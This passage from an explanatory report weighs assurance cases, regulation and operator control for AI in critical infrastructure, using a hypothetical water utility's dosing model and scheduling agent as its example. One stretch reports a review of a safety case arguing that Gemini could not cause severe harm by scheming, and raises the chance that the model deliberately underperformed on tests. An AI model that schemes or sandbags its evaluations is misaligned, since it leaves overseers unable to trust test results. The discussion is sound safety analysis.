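| Sub-claim 2 | The data represent all the river conditions in the top claim | Counts of readings in each condition over five years; sensor calibration records |
| Sub-claim 3 | The installed model underestimates by more than 0.3 no more than once a year | Independent tests on hidden data; three months in which the model proposes doses but does not set them |
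| Defeater of sub-claim 2 | The data contain almost no warm storms | Of 175,200 readings, 2,100 show cloudiness above 20 units, but only 12 of those show water above 15°C |

The defeater succeeds. Aldermere has plenty of readings from cloudy water and plenty from warm water, but the 12 that combine them all come from one August afternoon. Chlorine reacts faster in warm water, so these are conditions in which an underestimate is especially dangerous. Sub-claim 3 suffers too, because the hidden test data come from the same five years and have the same gap. (The three-month trial would not settle the matter either, since it covers only about 8,700 decisions.)

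Aldermere could narrow the top claim to exclude water that is both above 20 units and above 15°C. In those conditions it would hand control to the fallback mode, which would use a higher dose for bad weather. Or it could warm samples of storm water in a laboratory, measure how much chlorine they use, and then retrain and retest the model.

The controller would not have detected this problem, because on a warm, stormy day the river's flow and turbidity might both be within the tested range. The best reason for an operator with good protection to write an assurance case as well is that looking for defeaters can reveal dangers its monitors do not yet cover.

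### What nuclear and aviation regulators ask for

Since 2020, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which oversees British nuclear sites, has been studying how AI would fit into safety cases. That year the consultancy Adelard reviewed ONR's existing principles to find where AI might disrupt them. In 2023 Adelard wrote example safety, security and environmental cases for a regulatory sandbox, in which regulators and companies work through a proposed technology together before deployment. After piloting the sandbox process, ONR and the Environment Agency reported "limited established relevant good practice" for regulating AI, according to World Nuclear News' *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector*.

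The Canadian, British and US nuclear regulators published a joint paper on AI in September 2024. Nuclear Engineering International's *UK regulators issue nuclear AI guidelines* says the 27-page paper covers human and organisational factors, adding AI to existing nuclear systems, and managing AI from design to deployment. The regulators also suggested managing a system according to how much autonomy it has and what would happen if it failed. But CNSC, ONR and NRC (2024) stated that the paper was neither requirements nor guidance, so an operator cannot satisfy any of the three regulators simply by following it.

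Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), written for ONR, develops the same two measures. Risk under the autonomy measure is low for AI that informs or advises (unless it could mislead staff about a critical decision), medium for AI with limited control, and high for full autonomy. The other measure combines a failure's effect on safety functions with how easily monitors or staff would notice the failure. A failure with a significant effect is a medium risk if they would notice it and a high risk otherwise. At Aldermere, staff can detect an underdose while the outlet analyser works, but perhaps not once it drifts, so the model's grade depends partly on equipment outside the AI.

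Many organisations have published principles for AI, such as transparency and human oversight, but Adelard found little discussion of how to apply them to a real system. It proposes turning each principle into a claim, with sub-claims and a description of the evidence an operator should provide. It also judges current AI standards too immature to be a solid foundation. In Adelard's plan, regulators would accept the first AI for low-integrity uses in the second phase, which is one to five years away. The nuclear industry is still early in the first phase.

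Later work has mostly been practice exercises. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes an international project that wrote a mock safety case for AI monitoring a nuclear plant in real time. In May, ONR (2026) published the findings of a seven-month sandbox on computer vision and data classification. These exercises show companies what questions to expect but do not settle which answers an inspector would accept.

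Aviation is closer to having rules. Developers of ordinary flight software can trace each requirement to the code that carries it out, which is impossible for a learned model. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore developed learning assurance. Like AMLAS, it extends the checks to the data, the training and the conditions in which the model will work. EASA published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers AI that assists people and AI that works in a team with them, and that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to build the framework into the rules for particular areas of aviation. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) still presented NPA 2025-07 as a proposed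 amendment, alongside a concept paper marked "Proposed Issue 03". Aircraft manufacturers, unlike Aldermere, can therefore see roughly what evidence they will need, but they cannot yet rely on the details.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel touched a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a completed safety case, written by BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team with QinetiQ as independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the report of the official inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

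The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, quotes passages in which the inquiry blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) told the nuclear industry that the safety case had left 40% of the risks open or poorly controlled, including the fatal one, and was still signed off during a slide presentation. The crews and engineers at the aircraft's base had no part in writing it, and few knew it existed. He thought military safety cases were generally written to argue that an aircraft was safe, when their purpose should have been to find out what might make it unsafe.

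Aldermere could easily do the same. If the dosing model had run for two years without an incident, the engineer writing the case might treat warm storms as a curiosity and the clean record as the real evidence. The format of claims and evidence does not prevent this, and a neat diagram could make the resulting case more convincing.

Haddon-Cave still considered safety cases invaluable. He wanted the armed forces to write their own short "risk cases", with the people who fly and maintain the aircraft playing a major part. The Ministry of Defence accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases, though Feakins and colleagues report that it reviewed and rejected the risk-case method.

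Supporters of assurance cases rely mainly on independent challenge and recorded defeaters to prevent another failure like Nimrod's. QinetiQ's involvement did not prevent that failure, so evidently a reviewer must not only be independent but also try to show that the system is unsafe. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues did this with Google DeepMind's published argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming (secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend). DeepMind argued that a model would need both awareness of its own situation and the stealth of a highly skilled human, and that Gemini lacked at least one of them.

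The reviewers looked for an example of severe harm that required no stealth, and found the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, when a faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. They also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments for the opposite conclusion. The review took six people about one day a week for three months. It is some evidence that a determined outsider can find important gaps, but Bloomfield helped invent the method being tested, and the reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case for a real decision or only for research.

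Writing an objection down makes it harder to forget. *Defeater Cards* (2026) offers a template with spaces for the claim being challenged, the source of the doubt, when and where it applies, the response and the remaining risk. From Aldermere's card for warm storms, a later engineer could learn why the model must switch off above 20 units and 15°C. Bloomfield and Rushby regard a case as unfinished until its authors have refuted every defeater or accepted the remaining risk. If someone had had the authority to enforce that rule, nobody could have signed off the Nimrod case with so many risks open.

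More records also mean more paperwork, which Haddon-Cave saw as part of the problem. ONR is simplifying its safety-case guidance, as it announced in *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026), while AMLAS calls for 34 pieces of evidence about a single model. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that safety cases are bad for developers' thinking, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues, one of whom helped write AMLAS, reply that a proper case does collect evidence about risks, from the start of development until the system is retired. Greenblatt's criticism seems right about cases that a team writes after it has decided to deploy. It applies less to Aldermere's example, where the argument changed the conditions under which the utility would use its model.

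### What a case can say about a general-purpose model

Aldermere would find it much harder to write a case for its language-model agent. AMLAS requires evidence about the training data and the developers' decisions, and the supplier holds that evidence. But the supplier built the model for thousands of uses and cannot analyse the hazards of a waterworks it has never seen. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that whoever builds the application must do that analysis, although nobody understands the model's inner workings well.

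Testing only partly fills the gap. In the DeepMind case, Barrett and colleagues thought the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini did poorly on DeepMind's stealth tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked such stealth in actual use. DeepMind also had no proof that the model had not deliberately underperformed. Feakins and colleagues object more generally to calling a system safe because tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers' confidence comes mostly from decisions they made throughout the design, although they also test engines by firing birds at them.

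Aldermere can still make strong claims about how it uses the agent. It can show from access settings that no schedule takes effect until staff accept it, and from software tests that the system rejects any schedule that would take the reservoirs below 40 million litres. Both claims hold regardless of how the model works. The claim that the agent's schedules are good is weaker. If staff replayed 200 past days and approved the schedules for 196 of them, Aldermere would have evidence about days like those, but very little about a flood or a regional power cut.

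Even this evidence applies only to the model that Aldermere tested. Barrett and colleagues recommend stating in a case how long it remains valid. For the agent, that may be 30 days, because the supplier gives 30 days' notice before replacing the model. Aldermere would then have to repeat its tests on the new model before the change, or have staff write the schedules until the tests were complete.

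## The case for governing risk through frameworks and law

When the supplier replaces the language model behind Aldermere's agent, someone has to notice the change, repeat the tests and decide whether staff may keep using the schedules. Supporters of governance want the utility and its supplier to agree in advance who will do this, and many want the law to penalise organisations that don't.

Supporters of this approach start from the fact that risk changes during a system's life. A dosing model that worked well in its first year can become unsafe after a new farm upstream changes the river, a technician fits a different sensor, or the engineer who understood the model retires. Supporters also think each party's duties should depend on what it knows. Only the supplier knows how it trained the agent, and only Aldermere knows how its reservoirs behave in a drought, so neither can manage the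 risk alone. The effort should match the possible harm, so the chlorine dose would get far more attention than a chatbot that answers questions about bills.

### The four functions of the NIST framework

The main American statement of this view is the *AI Risk Management Framework*, released in January 2023 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency that develops technical standards but does not regulate. Organisations use the framework voluntarily, and it groups their work into four functions.

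The first is to govern, which means setting policies, making named people responsible and deciding how to deal with suppliers. Aldermere might put its head of water quality in charge of the dosing model, with authority to switch it off, and its operations manager in charge of the agent. The framework also calls for contingency plans in case a high-risk third-party system fails. Aldermere can use its fallback mode if the agent fails.

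Mapping means describing what the system is for, whom it affects, what could go wrong and how much risk the organisation will tolerate. Aldermere would record, for example, that the dosing model depends on the agent's target residual. With this description, the utility can decide whether to use the AI at all.

Measuring means testing the system and tracking it over time. Aldermere would count how often the dosing model underestimates chlorine use by more than 0.3 milligrams per litre, and how often staff change the agent's schedules. The framework also calls for evidence that a system can fail safely when it operates beyond the limits of its knowledge, as the dosing model would in a warm storm.

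Managing means acting on the results by ranking the risks, reducing or accepting them, and responding to incidents. If the dosing model made two large underestimates in a month, the head of water quality would switch dosing to the fallback mode and find out why. Aldermere might then need to revise its description of the river, which would mean returning to mapping.

The NIST framework does not give Aldermere a number to meet, because it leaves each organisation to choose its own tolerance for risk. This lets a bank and a waterworks use the same framework, but it also means that two waterworks can follow it faithfully while one accepts ten times as many unsafe doses as the other.

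In December 2026, NIST released a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment (NIST, 2026). The draft keeps the four functions. SI stands for "super intelligence", which some US agencies now write instead of "AI", even for everyday uses such as detecting bank fraud.

### Profiles for infrastructure and cyber security

NIST adapts its general frameworks to particular settings by writing profiles. In April 2026 it announced one for critical infrastructure in a two-page concept note. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) lists deterministic behaviour, explainability, graceful degradation and fail-safe operation among the sector's stringent requirements.

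Graceful degradation means a system loses performance gradually when conditions worsen. For example, if Aldermere's cloudiness sensor failed, the dosing model could raise its average dose from 1.5 to 1.7 milligrams per litre as a precaution and alert the staff. Fail-safe operation means a failure leaves the equipment in a safe state, as when the relay closes the outlet. The dosing model could meet both requirements and is already deterministic. The agent, like most language models, would be hard to make deterministic.

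The note gives eight examples of AI systems, each with features that could make it more trustworthy:

- AI agents that respond to cyber attacks within tested guardrails
- plant monitoring that resists malicious inputs and checks for conditions outside the range in which engineers verified it
- deterministic diagnostic assistants that give traceable reasons, using a list of the AI components they contain
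- models that combine physics with learning to keep a system stable, with performance guarantees that others can verify
- robots and vehicles with several kinds of sensor, redundant safety systems and deterministic fail-safe controllers
- simulated copies of data centres that help keep them running in an emergency without overloading fragile utilities
- optimisation systems that degrade gracefully and alert human supervisors
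- compliance monitoring that explains its findings and keeps a person in the loop

Engineers who want to confine AI would welcome many of these features, and advocates of assurance cases would welcome the verifiable guarantees. Governance is therefore partly a way to get operators to ask for the engineering that the other two positions recommend. Sheh and Stanley want the profile to help operators tell developers and suppliers, in terms they can act on, what a trustworthy system must do. But the note has no thresholds or test methods, so Aldermere could not yet copy its requirements into a contract and check whether the supplier had met them.

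NIST does not appear to have published a draft of the profile by early December 2026. According to NIST's *AI RMF Profile on Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure*, the agency has set up a community of interest, open to every sector and to suppliers, to comment as the work proceeds. The profile will also have to fit the new version of the framework it is based on, which is still a draft.

NIST released a preliminary draft of its *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), known as the Cyber AI Profile, in December 2025 and took comments until the end of January. The profile has three focus areas. "Secure" covers protecting the AI itself, for example by preventing an intruder from altering the records on which Aldermere trains its dosing model. "Defend" covers using AI to detect and respond to attacks, and "thwart" covers resisting attackers who use AI. The profile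 adds these priorities to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which many organisations already follow.

NIST is also revising its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026). A draft released in September extends the guide's coverage to the water and wastewater sectors and discusses the growing links between industrial equipment and the cloud. A water utility such as Aldermere therefore has a lot of relevant advice from one agency, but much of it is in draft, and the utility would have to work out for itself how the documents fit together.

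### Which infrastructure systems the EU AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes many of these practices compulsory for AI systems it classes as high-risk. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks up the Act with this year's changes. The entry for critical infrastructure covers AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity.

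That list is narrower than most definitions of critical infrastructure, since it does not mention payment networks or wastewater treatment. Aircraft and railways come mainly under their own safety laws, and EU lawmakers are to add similar requirements for AI to those laws.

Even within the listed sectors, the Act covers only safety components. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) rewrote the definition in July. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used only for non-safety aspects of efficiency, performance or convenience does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The original Act gives monitoring water pressure as an example of a safety component, and excludes components used only for cyber security.

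If Aldermere were in the EU, its dosing model would probably qualify because a failure could leave too little chlorine in the water and make people ill. The amended law lets whoever provides the system determine its intended purpose, but the model would still qualify on this ground if its stated purpose were to save chlorine. The definition does not settle whether to judge a model with or without the protection around it, such as the relay that closes Aldermere's outlet before anyone drinks the water. Judging the model without that protection would be wiser, since the public's risk still depends on how often the relay has to act.

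The language-model agent is harder to classify. It exists to save electricity, staff approve its schedules, and a bad schedule endangers people only if something else also goes wrong, so its supplier would probably argue that it is not a safety component. The Act also exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they only prepare material for a person's assessment. A supplier that relies on this exemption must document its reasons before selling the system, and the authorities can ask to see them.

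### What the Act requires and of whom

The Act calls an organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets or uses it under its own name a provider. An organisation that uses the system is a deployer. Usually a supplier is the provider and an operator is the deployer, but Aldermere commissioned its dosing model for its own plant and would be both. These are the main duties attached to a high-risk system:

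| Subject | Duty under the Act | What it would mean for the dosing model |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Look for foreseeable risks throughout the system's life, reduce them, and test against thresholds chosen in advance | Set a limit, such as one unsafe dose a year, before testing begins |
| Data | Use data that represent the people and places concerned and have as few errors as possible | Deal with the lack of readings from warm storms |
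| Logging | Record events automatically and keep the logs for at least six months | Keep the model's inputs, doses and version as well as the sensor readings |
| Human oversight | Let competent people understand, override and stop the system | Teach staff when the model is weak; keep the off switch |
| Accuracy and robustness | State the system's accuracy; make it withstand faults and attacks, for example with back-ups | Publish its errors for each kind of weather; maintain the fallback mode |
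| Incidents | Report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days | Report an illness that the model probably caused |

Most of these duties fall on the provider. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep the logs it controls. If the deployer thinks the system has become dangerous, it must stop using the system and tell the provider and the authorities. A company that breaks the main rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

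If the authorities treated Aldermere's agent as high-risk, the supplier could no longer delete its records after 30 days, and the data duty would give an inspector a reason to ask about warm storms. But the Act generally lets providers of infrastructure systems assess their own compliance, so no outsider would have to ask about warm storms before the system goes into use.

The reporting rules would also miss some useful warnings. A serious incident must involve actual harm, such as injury or serious damage to property, or a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure, which the provider must report within two days. If the dosing model set an unsafe dose but the relay closed the outlet in time, Aldermere would have no serious incident to report. A two-day loss of supply might not count either if service then returned to normal. Other utilities using a similar model would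 benefit from hearing about both.

### The delay to December 2027

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The July amendment, which entered into force six days before that date, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for infrastructure and the other uses listed with it, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts. It also postponed the rules that define high-risk systems, so in practice the duty to report incidents involving those systems is delayed too.

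The European Union gave two main reasons for the delay. The technical standards for compliance, the national authorities and the assessment arrangements were all late, and keeping the original date would have raised costs by more than was justified. After Parliament and Council negotiators agreed the change in May, the European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* said that the new dates would help ensure that standards and other support were in place first. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* said the same deal was meant to prevent legal uncertainty.

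This is a reasonable argument for some of the duties. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and without a standard Aldermere would have to guess whether one unsafe dose a year was appropriate. If it guessed wrong, it might withdraw an acceptable model or buy tests that the authorities later reject.

The argument against the delay is strongest for duties that need no new standard. Aldermere can already keep logs for six months, name a competent overseer and tell the authorities when people fall ill. Lawmakers could have started these duties in 2026 and postponed those that depend on technical detail. Pendleton and colleagues, writing about the United States, warn that infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than they can protect against its risks. A further 16 months without legal duties gives that gap more time to grow in Europe.

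The delay also affects systems long after it ends. The Act will not apply to a high-risk system put into use before the new date unless its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Under the amendment, a supplier that lawfully sells one unit before the deadline may keep selling units of the same type and model under the old rules, as long as the design is unchanged. A private water company could therefore install a dosing system in 2029 with none of the Act's high-risk duties, because another company bought the same system in 2027. Infrastructure equipment often lasts for decades, so this exemption may matter more than the 16-month delay.

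The new date is fixed whether or not the standards are finished. The amendment requires the Commission to have supporting measures ready in time. If they are late again, lawmakers will have to choose between enforcing duties that companies find unclear and postponing them a second time.

### Binding rules for electricity and supervision of banks

The electricity sector governs risk through binding standards. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the high-voltage grid, which become mandatory in the United States when the federal energy regulator approves them. Auditors check that companies follow the standards, and the largest penalties exceed $1 million a day for each violation.

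NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards cover cyber security, and their strictest rules apply to computers whose loss or misuse would affect the grid within 15 minutes. Because this test depends on consequences and not on whether the computer runs AI, regulators don't have to rewrite it for each new technology. A model that adjusts power flows in real time could easily meet it. The California assistant that checks the next day's outage requests probably would not, though a mistake it missed could still cause trouble a day later.

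For the control systems with the highest potential impact, NERC's CIP standards require operators to authorise each software change and first test whether it would weaken the security controls. A supplier therefore could not replace a model in such a system without the operator's approval. But a model whose forecasts had become worse could still pass the security test, because CIP does not require forecasts to be accurate. Other NERC standards come closer to doing so. One requires grid operators to assess the state of the system at least every 30 minutes, whatever software they use, so they remain responsible for the assessment even if the AI fails.

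Voluntary guidance still fills gaps around these rules. Ampyx Cyber's *DOE Cloud Cybersecurity Profile* (2026) describes a voluntary profile that the US Department of Energy published on 1 December to help energy companies use cloud computing securely. The profile mentions the CIP standards only once. Patrick Miller, who wrote the guide, picks out six places that companies bound by CIP should read closely. A grid operator that follows the profile would still have to check that its cloud service complies with the mandatory standards.

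Banks have a regime somewhere between guidance and law. OCC (2026), from the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, gives examiners a framework for evaluating how banks use AI. It sorts uses into risk tiers and covers suppliers, operational resilience, testing, documentation and independent challenge. Because examiners can ask about each of these, banks have a practical reason to prepare answers, even where no rule specifies exactly what they must do.

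### The Homeland Security framework

In November 2024, the US Department of Homeland Security published a voluntary framework that divides responsibility for AI in critical infrastructure among cloud and computing providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and government. The department wrote it with an advisory board that included the heads of several leading AI companies.

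Cloud providers were to vet their hardware and software suppliers and watch for suspicious activity. Developers were to build security into their models and test them for dangerous capabilities. Operators were to protect the systems they used, tell the public how they used AI, and monitor its performance in practice. They were also to report what they learned to the developers, who could then improve the model. This division of duties suits Aldermere better than a single checklist would, because the supplier might never learn that its schedules ran the reservoirs low unless the utility told it.

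The framework lost its political support within ten weeks. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order on AI that had led to the board's creation, and the department ended all memberships of its advisory committees. Operators lost no legal protections because the framework had never created any. Anyone can still use the framework's division of labour, but developers face no penalty for ignoring it.

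Nearly two years later, NIST was still trying to settle some of the same questions. More than 400 people attended its workshop on AI incidents in May 2026. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), further work includes clarifying how those who develop, deploy and use the models should coordinate and who is responsible for what. If Aldermere's agent started producing dangerous schedules, the utility would need to know that evening whom to call, what records to preserve and who would warn the supplier's other customers.

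### Whether following the process makes a system reliable

An operator can follow a good process and still run a bad system. The Nimrod, for example, remained unsafe despite years of risk management. Suppose Aldermere holds monthly risk meetings, keeps its register up to date and reports the dosing model's average error to its board. It could do all this for five years without noticing that it had only 12 readings from warm storms. Or it could notice the gap, record the risk as "low" and accept it.

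Defenders can reply that this would be poor risk management, and that a competent reviewer who applied the framework's questions about data and limits would find the gap. They can also point to the EU's requirement to choose test thresholds in advance, which makes it harder to explain away a bad result. But the provider chooses the thresholds, and could set one that permitted ten unsafe doses a year. The defence would be much stronger with evidence that operators who follow a framework have fewer failures than similar operators who don't. Sheh and Stanley's concept note contains no such evidence, and collecting it would require incident reporting that is still missing.

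One advantage of a governance process over a test is that it continues. A laboratory test could show that the dosing model worked on last year's river, but only someone with continuing responsibility will ask whether the river has changed. Governance therefore seems necessary for an AI that stays in use for years, but showing that the AI is good enough also requires a numerical target and tests of the system itself.

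The delays are a more practical problem. An operator installing an agent today has a NIST framework from January 2023, a concept note for infrastructure and an EU law whose relevant duties start in a year. Defenders can fairly say that Aldermere can name a responsible person or agree a limit on unsafe doses without waiting for any of them. Lawmakers can also avoid some delay by regulating the consequence of a failure without mentioning AI, as the electricity rules do. This works less well when authorities must specify how much testing a learned model needs, because they cannot take that from rules written for ordinary software.

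Another weakness of voluntary profiles is that the operators who most need them can ignore them. Goodwin's *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance* (2026) notes that the Cyber AI Profile will be voluntary for most organisations. Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* (2026) suggests that regulators, federal agencies and people suing after a failure may still treat it as a de facto benchmark for whether an organisation took enough care. If Aldermere poisoned its customers, a court might ask why it had ignored well-known advice from NIST.

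The threat of a lawsuit works best on an organisation with money to lose and lawyers to warn it. A small utility may never have read the profile, and a lawsuit comes only after the harm. Buyers can act sooner by writing parts of a profile into their contracts, which would bind any supplier that signed. Aldermere could ask for six months of records and the right to test each new model before it goes live. A large AI company might refuse, since a utility with 300,000 customers is a small account.

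The amended AI Act gives buyers some help with this. The provider of a high-risk system and any company supplying a model for it must agree in writing what information and technical access the provider will receive, or risk fines. An operator that turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one becomes its provider, and the original supplier must then share its documentation and the model's known failure modes with the operator and give it access for testing. This could apply to Aldermere if it let the agent set the target residual without staff approval.

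The supplier can avoid this second duty by clearly specifying beforehand, for example in its standard terms, that customers must not change its system into a high-risk one. Aldermere would then have a provider's legal duties but no right under that rule to the documents and access it needs to fulfil them.

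## The case for operator control over compute, data and models

Aldermere is responsible for its customers' water even if a supplier withdraws the agent or withholds documents the utility needs. Advocates of operator control conclude that an organisation with this responsibility must also control what its service depends on, which for AI means the computing resources (compute), the data and the model.

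Many of them call this sovereign AI, a name that covers two aims. Governments want their country to be independent of other countries, while operators want to be independent of their suppliers. In a parliamentary debate (Hansard, 2026), the British MP Martin Wrigley defined sovereign technology as "something that a foreign power could not switch off". Technology from a supplier in Aldermere's own country could meet that definition, but the supplier could still switch the agent off.

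### Location, law, technical control and ownership

Suppose Aldermere is in Europe, and an American company runs the agent in a data centre in the next town. Data residency (where the supplier stores and processes the data) is then local. Legal jurisdiction extends to the United States, because the US CLOUD Act lets American authorities demand data that American companies hold abroad. The supplier's engineers have technical control because they hold the administrator accounts and encryption keys. Ownership is split, since Aldermere owns its sensor readings and the supplier owns the model.

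Advocates generally agree that a local data centre is not enough, but they disagree about what to add. In TechRadar's *Beyond general-purpose AI*, Andrew Henderson argues that critical services should keep every stage of an AI system, from training to monitoring, under one country's law. Lboukili (2026), in *How to Create a Path to Real AI Sovereignty*, puts more weight on technical control and compares two imaginary organisations. One runs a closed model on domestic machines but would have to delete it if the vendor ended the licence. The other uses a foreign cloud but holds its own encryption keys, has tested the model itself and has staff who could switch it to another vendor.

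The second organisation seems better placed in a dispute with its vendor. But it would have no advantage if a foreign government ordered the cloud company to stop serving it, unless its staff could act before the order took effect.

Some advocates of operator control have a commercial interest in it. Henderson is chief technology officer of the software company OneAdvanced. Varun Sharma, who proposes tests of control in TechRadar's *Five questions*, founded the company NEUVIOR. In SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan*, the head of a data-centre company says that countries with secure computing will have an economic and strategic advantage. They may be right, but someone who sells domestic hosting has little reason to mention that a better contract or a manual fallback might be enough.

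Researchers who don't sell hosting have raised similar concerns. A team that briefed Parliament in 2026 argued that Britain hosts a lot of AI infrastructure but doesn't fully control enough of it to rely on when it matters most, according to the University of Oxford's *UK cannot rely on access to the world's most advanced AI*. Governments have mixed motives. British ministers hope their £1.1 billion plan, which includes £750 million for a national supercomputer and domestic chips, will bring growth as well as resilience.

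### Europe's scale of sovereignty

The most detailed attempt to grade sovereignty is the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), a law proposed on 3 June and not yet adopted. The Commission estimates that three companies from outside the EU control more than 70% of the European cloud market, and it worries that decisions taken abroad could interrupt services in Europe. The proposal sets four sovereignty levels for cloud providers that serve public bodies. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) describes these levels in detail.

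| Level | Main requirements for the cloud provider |
|---|---|
| 1 | Keep infrastructure and customer data in the EU; if under foreign control, guarantee that no foreign authority can require reports of unexploited security flaws |
| 2 | Keep the staff who run the service in the EU too; if under foreign control, take measures to keep the service going and avoid exposure to foreign sanctions |
| 3 | Be EU-owned and EU-controlled, unless the Commission has approved the foreign country concerned |
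| 4 | Be free of foreign control without exception, and keep effective control of every software component |

Almost every provider to the public sector would need level 1. National governments would then assess which activities need a higher level, in sectors that include water, energy, health and transport. Some private operators could carry out similar assessments, which the Commission might later make compulsory. Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services* reports that most public services are expected to need only levels 1 and 2. American companies could still reach those levels. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, conceded that the top levels would be very difficult for them while the CLOUD Act is in force, according to Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans*.

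Several organisations, mostly from outside the EU, consider the proposal discriminatory, according to European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). By contrast, Warso and Irion, in Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), think it is more likely to preserve the status quo than to help European open-source providers grow.

The European Commission already grades providers when it buys cloud services for itself. Before awarding €180 million of contracts to four providers in April 2026, it scored bidders on 48 criteria in eight categories, including legal exposure, supply chain and technology. The Commission's *Sovereign Cloud Framework explained* (2026) lists data sovereignty, technological autonomy and full sovereignty among its thresholds.

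Such scales are useful for comparing providers' exposure to foreign governments, but they do much less to protect an operator's independence from its provider. As Inside Global Tech describes them, none of the four proposed levels would give Aldermere a say in when its supplier replaced the agent's model.

### Four places to run a model

An operator can rent a share of a supplier's service, use a dedicated cloud region (data centres that a cloud company sets apart for one country or group of customers), run its own servers, or put a small model inside a device such as a controller. The arrangements vary with the contract, but this is how they usually differ:

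| Where the model runs | Who can switch it off | Who can inspect it | Who updates it | Who repairs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared service | The supplier, its cloud company, or a government with power over either | The supplier; customers see the outputs | The supplier, for many customers at once | The supplier |
| Dedicated cloud region | The cloud company or the operator | The operator sees settings and logs; the cloud company can reach the machines | The cloud company updates the platform; the operator may choose the model version | The cloud company |
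| Operator's own servers | The operator; a licensor can also withdraw permission | The operator, as far as its licence and skills allow | The operator | The operator or its contractor |
| On the device | The operator, and the manufacturer if it has remote access | Often only the manufacturer | The manufacturer issues updates; the operator installs them | The manufacturer, often by replacing the device |

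Choosing where to run a model is separate from choosing who makes it. CISA and ASD's ACSC describe three ways to obtain AI for a plant: buy a finished system, have a vendor adapt one, or build one in-house, which gives the operator complete control over the design. The agencies also tell operators to consider whether they can maintain it.

Aldermere's dosing model runs on the utility's own server and could probably fit on a controller, since it takes a few numbers as input and outputs one. The language model behind the agent is harder to move. A large one needs racks of expensive accelerator chips, and a smaller one that fits on a single machine may write worse schedules.

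Owning the server also leaves the operator partly dependent on suppliers. Sharma points out that a supplier may keep remote administrative access or be the only source of scarce chips. If the firm that installed Aldermere's server can still log in remotely, it shares control of the dosing model, even if no one intended that.

### Confidential computing and remote attestation

An operator that has to use someone else's machine can still limit what the machine's owner sees. Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and on the network, but a processor normally has to decrypt data before it can work on them. Confidential computing uses chips that keep a program's memory encrypted and separate from everything else on the machine, so that even an administrator cannot read it. Remote attestation lets a distant customer check that such a chip is running the expected program. For Aldermere's agent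 it could work like this:

1. Aldermere sends the machine a new random number.
2. As the program and model load, the system computes a fingerprint of them, a short code that changes if any part of them changes.
3. The chip signs the fingerprint and the random number, using a secret key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
4. Aldermere checks the signature with the manufacturer's certificates and compares the fingerprint with the one it recorded when it tested the agent.
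5. If everything matches, Aldermere sends its reservoir levels and maintenance orders in a form that only this program can decrypt.

A successful check is good evidence that a genuine chip has loaded the same software that Aldermere tested. The random number shows that the answer is new and not a copy of an earlier one. If the supplier replaced the model without telling Aldermere, the fingerprint would change and Aldermere could refuse to send its data.

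The check does not show that the schedules are good, because a bad model also has a fingerprint. It also cannot stop the supplier from switching the machine off. Aldermere must still trust the chip manufacturer and assume that nobody has tampered with the hardware. In 2025, academic researchers recovered secret keys from some server chips by attaching inexpensive equipment to the memory. The attack requires physical access, which a data centre's staff have.

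### Documented cut-offs

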